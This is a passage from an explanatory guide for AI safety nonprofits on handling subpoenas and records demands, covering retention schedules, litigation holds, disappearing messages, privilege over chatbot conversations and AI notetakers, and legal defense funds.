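Under a retention schedule, staff might delete chat messages after 90 days and routine emails after two years, but keep grant agreements and research records much longer. A lab should also keep any messages or emails explaining why it excluded a test result, since it may need them to defend the paper.

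A group should buy insurance before a demand arrives, because insurers may refuse to cover it afterwards. Tyler Johnston says they refused to cover The Midas Project after it received one. The group should also ask the insurer in writing whether the policy pays for answering a subpoena when nobody has sued the group.

A nonprofit's agreement with a university can require the university to warn it promptly when it receives a records request, so that the nonprofit can point out confidential material or ask a court to intervene. The agreement can't keep emails secret if the records law requires their release.

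Much of the early fight over the Climatic Research Unit's data was about a list of weather stations that the unit could have published. An AI lab can publish its prompts, scoring rules and excluded runs with each paper, though it would have good reason to withhold a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

### When deletion becomes destruction of evidence

An organization can normally delete old messages routinely, but it has to stop deleting relevant ones when its duty to preserve evidence begins. Many courts say this happens when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable. According to the official committee note in EDRM's *Rule 37*, judges should consider how clearly the organization knew that litigation was likely and that the information would be relevant.

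A letter from an AI company's lawyers threatening to sue for defamation probably starts a group's duty to preserve records, though publishing a report that criticizes the company probably doesn't. After receiving such a letter, the group should keep its drafts and its messages with sources, even if no lawsuit follows. A group that hears that a close ally has received a subpoena may have no legal duty yet, but it would be wise to stop deleting messages on the same subject. Phil Jones's emails about deletion at East Anglia show how bad deleting messages can look.

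Groups usually stop deleting records by issuing a litigation hold, an instruction to keep everything relevant. A good hold names the subjects and dates it covers, lists the places where records might be, including personal phones, and applies to future messages too. Someone then has to turn off automatic deletion and check that everyone has understood the instruction.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies only if a party to a lawsuit should have kept the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. The judge then has two sets of options:

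- If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the missing evidence.
- If the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can presume that it was unfavorable, tell the jury to presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

Even gross carelessness isn't enough for the harsher penalties. Under the committee note, judges should also consider a party's resources and accept a cheaper method of preservation if it works about as well.

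Rule 37(e) is written for parties to a lawsuit, so it is poorly suited to a nonprofit that has only received a subpoena. If such a group destroys what the subpoena asked for, it is more likely to face contempt of court than sanctions under the rule. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can also be a crime. A group that sues to block a demand, as First Choice and Media Matters did, becomes a party, so the rule applies to it in full.

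### Disappearing messages

In June 2022, World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) sent its executives a litigation hold about sexual misconduct allegations against Vince McMahon, its controlling shareholder. The notice told them to keep automatic deletion from destroying relevant texts. Several instead set their Signal chats with McMahon to delete messages quickly. On the day the Justice Department asked WWE for information about McMahon, the company's president, Nick Khan, set his chat to delete messages after one hour.

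Shareholders later sued over the company's sale, alleging that McMahon had steered it to a friend who had offered him a job and help with the investigation. Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*, found that the executives had been at least reckless. He decided to presume that a few facts about McMahon's and Khan's conduct and motives are true unless the two disprove them with clear and convincing evidence.

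The executives argued that the first hold was about misconduct, not the sale, and that the company didn't send one about the sale until January 2023. Laster replied that the missing chats could have covered both subjects, and that by the end of August 2022 the executives should have expected a lawsuit over the sale. A group therefore can't rely on the date or wording of its own hold notice.

Delaware allows severe penalties for recklessness, while the federal rule requires intent, but federal courts have punished disappearing messages too. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Pable v. Chicago Transit Authority* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's lawsuit because of deleted evidence and his lawyer's misconduct. While the case was pending, he had set new messages in a Signal chat with his supervisor to vanish 24 hours after being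 read, according to The Employer Handbook's *This Retaliation Lawsuit Got Deleted Literally*. The financial penalties Berman lists for him and his lawyer total about $150,000. An AI safety group suing an official for retaliation could lose a good case in the same way.

Using Signal isn't itself a problem. In a 2023 case cited by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal court found no destruction of evidence where people had used the app without turning on disappearing messages. Signal keeps messages indefinitely by default, but any participant in a chat can set a timer that deletes them for everyone. In a coalition's group chat, someone at another organization could therefore erase messages that a group has a duty to keep.

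### What attorney-client privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice and that they intend to keep, and do keep, confidential. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) applied this test and noted that courts read the privilege narrowly. Copying a lawyer on an email about how to win over a senator doesn't make the email privileged, and a document that wasn't already privileged doesn't become so when a client sends it to a lawyer.

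A group that shares its lawyer's advice with an outsider usually loses the right to withhold that advice from an opponent. If Encode had forwarded The Midas Project a memo from its lawyer about OpenAI's subpoena, OpenAI could have argued that the memo was no longer confidential. Many courts make an exception for allies who share a legal interest and agree to cooperate on it, but wanting the same AI bill to pass may not count. The lawyers should put such an agreement in writing before anyone shares advice.

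A separate protection, for work product, covers material prepared because of expected litigation and is harder to lose. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) explains that sharing work product with a friendly outsider generally doesn't waive the protection unless it makes an opponent much more likely to get the material. The memo might therefore still be protected as work product even if Encode had lost the privilege. But the federal rule protects documents prepared by or for a party to the lawsuit, so a group that has only received a subpoena may have trouble relying on it.

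### Conversations with chatbots

After Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defense. He gave Claude information from his lawyers and later shared its output with them. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording these conversations.

Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Attorney-client privilege didn't protect them because Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner had accepted a privacy policy that let Anthropic train its models on his conversations and disclose them to third parties, including in disputes and litigation. The documents weren't work product either, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it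 might arguably have counted as their agent.

Other judges have been more protective, at least of work product:

- In Michigan, a week before Rakoff published his reasons, a federal magistrate judge let a woman who was representing herself withhold her ChatGPT conversations. He called chatbots "tools, not persons".
- In Colorado, a federal court ruled in March that people representing themselves can protect such material. But the plaintiff did have to reveal which AI tool he had used, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026).
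- In Texas, a business court ruled on June 3 that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can be work product, Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reported.
- In New York, a state judge quashed a subpoena to OpenAI the next day. The plaintiffs had wanted the prompts, uploads and answers from the account of a defendant who was representing himself (Justice Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*).

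The Texas case is the most useful to a nonprofit because it concerned a company executive. The Michigan and Colorado rulings, which involved people representing themselves, are less applicable because organizations generally need a lawyer in federal court.

Part of Rakoff's reasoning also seems too broad. Email companies hold their customers' messages and hand some over when the law requires it, yet courts eventually accepted that emails to a lawyer can be privileged. His argument was stronger on Anthropic's right to train on the conversations and to disclose them without a subpoena. Privilege would be easier to defend for a business account whose contract forbids both, though Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the ruling could reach some business tools.

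For now, a group shouldn't paste its lawyer's advice into a consumer chatbot. If it wants AI help with a subpoena, the lawyer should direct the work. The group should also keep friends from using chatbots to help on their own. New England Biz Law Update (2026) reported that a judge refused to protect ChatGPT material that a plaintiff had asked his romantic partner to make. An ally who asked a chatbot about a group's case might create the same problem.

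None of these rulings protects everyday chatbot use. If a policy director spends months discussing a bill with a chatbot before any dispute, the conversations are neither legal advice nor preparation for a lawsuit. The group could still object that they are irrelevant or reveal its private strategy, but it should include them in its retention schedule, as it would emails. AI policy groups have an unusual reason to be careful, because a group that uses ChatGPT to plan a campaign against OpenAI is storing the plan on OpenAI's servers.

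### Meeting transcripts

AI notetakers create a record of conversations that people would once have forgotten. Lawyers for employees suing their employers now routinely ask for these transcripts, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A*. In one lawsuit filed in August 2026, a scientist says she was fired because she is a woman. A notetaker recorded the video call in which she was dismissed, kept running after she left, and sent her the transcript. In it, a colleague hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man".

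Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) recommends turning off automatic sharing and restricting recording of sensitive discussions. It also describes a ruling that Otter.ai, which makes an AI notetaker, was a third-party eavesdropper because it used customers' meetings for its own commercial purposes. That ruling would help an opponent argue that a recorded call with a lawyer wasn't confidential. As of June 2026, courts hadn't squarely decided whether a notetaker defeats attorney-client privilege, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026). The easy solution is to keep notetakers out of calls with lawyers and ask partners to do the same on coalition calls.

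### The first two weeks and after

The right order depends on the type of demand, but for a company's subpoena it is roughly this:

1. Write down when and how it arrived, and find the deadline. For objections to a federal document subpoena, it is 14 days at most. A deposition requires a motion instead.
2. Stop deletion the same day and send a litigation hold to everyone who may have relevant records, including contractors and board members.
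3. Call a lawyer and tell the insurer. Ask the lawyer about warning people whose confidential messages the demand covers.
4. Send specific written objections, on grounds such as relevance, burden and privilege.
5. Negotiate over whose files to search, for which dates and with which search terms, and get any agreement in writing.
6. Get a protective order before handing anything over.
7. If the talks fail, decide whether to go to court or wait for the company to do so.

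A protective order should now include rules on AI. On December 2, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that a man whom Airbnb was suing had broken such an order by giving an AI agent access to a folder of the company's confidential files without first certifying certain safeguards, as the order required. He had argued that he never uploaded anything, because the files stayed on his own drive (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). A nonprofit that has to give its emails to an AI company could ask for a similar clause to stop the company from feeding them to its own models.

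When a company sends the demand, objecting and waiting usually costs less than going to court first, because the company may never file a motion to compel. Encode objected and heard nothing more. Waiting can be riskier when the demand comes from a government, because some states expect the recipient to go to court and because donors or partners may leave in the meantime. But a group that sues first has to pay for a lawsuit, and the government can then demand evidence from it as a party to the case.

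The group also has to decide whether to speak publicly. Nathan Calvin waited two months to do so, until SB 53 was law, and then won a lot of sympathy. Publicity can also help other recipients find each other and compare objections. Before speaking, a group should check that no law or court order requires secrecy. It shouldn't quote its lawyer's advice, because that could waive the privilege. It should describe the demand accurately, because the sender may publish it in full, as Jason Kwon did with OpenAI's requests to Encode.

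Whatever the group decides, it should save the public statements of whoever sent the demand. The Texas attorney general's press release and interviews were Media Matters' best evidence against him.

### What two people can do cheaply

A two-person nonprofit can do most of the preparation in a day or two. It needs a one-page retention schedule, a spreadsheet of grants, a draft litigation hold and written instructions for turning off deletion in each app it uses. It should also find a lawyer willing to take an urgent call, perhaps through a law school clinic or a firm that does free work for nonprofits. It should do this before a demand arrives, because fourteen days is not long to find one.

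When a subpoena arrives, a two-person group can export both members' mailboxes and chat histories instead of hiring a specialist to copy every device. Its lawyer can then send an objection letter and offer something narrower instead, such as a sworn statement about one funder. Good funding records would let the members sign that statement with confidence.

A long fight over a motion to compel is expensive. It took Amazon Watch ten briefs and a hearing to beat Chevron, so a tiny group needs either free lawyers or a compromise.

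### The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund

Scott Mandia, Joshua Wolfe and Charles Zeller founded the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in 2011 to help Michael Mann with the lawsuit over his University of Virginia emails. The fund began by raising more than $100,000 for his legal bills, according to its *15 Years of Defending Science*.

Mann won his case in 2014, but by then the fund was helping 12 to 15 scientists a year. That November it hired its first executive director, the lawyer Lauren Kurtz (Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Ten Years of Defending Science*). It now has about eight staff, most with legal training, plus outside lawyers who work for free. It says it has helped hundreds of scientists.

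It mostly gives free advice, runs workshops and holds legal clinics at scientific conferences, where researchers can talk privately to a lawyer before any legal trouble starts. It also files briefs, and in January 2017 it asked a federal court to protect roughly 8,000 pages of correspondence among nine climate scientists.

The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund offers free guides, including a series of pocket guides and a 2017 report on how each of the 50 states protects scientific records. Its *CSLDF Timeline, 2011* calls the report the first in-depth analysis of its kind. An AI researcher at a public university could use the report too, since state records laws don't usually distinguish computer science from climate science. Courts and legislatures have changed some of those laws since 2017, so the researcher would need to check whether the report is still current for their state.

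### Help for AI researchers and advocates

The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund says it is the only American organization that offers free legal help and training to scientists at universities and government agencies who are attacked by groups that want to discredit science. If that's right, AI researchers have no equivalent. An AI researcher could reasonably ask the fund for advice, since it has expanded from climate to other environmental research, but it doesn't list AI among its subjects.

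SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees of large AI companies who report dangers, but they don't give an outside nonprofit a lawyer when a company subpoenas its emails. Civil liberties groups sometimes help, as the ACLU of Virginia did when it urged the University of Virginia to fight Cuccinelli's demand. But they tend to choose cases that raise an important principle, and a small group facing a broad but ordinary subpoena may mostly need someone to write an objection letter and negotiate.

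A shared fund for AI safety groups could pay for many such letters at the cost of one long court case. The fund would have to choose its donors carefully. If Musk or a competing AI company contributed, OpenAI would have a real financial link to ask about, and every group that took the fund's help might have to answer questions about the money.
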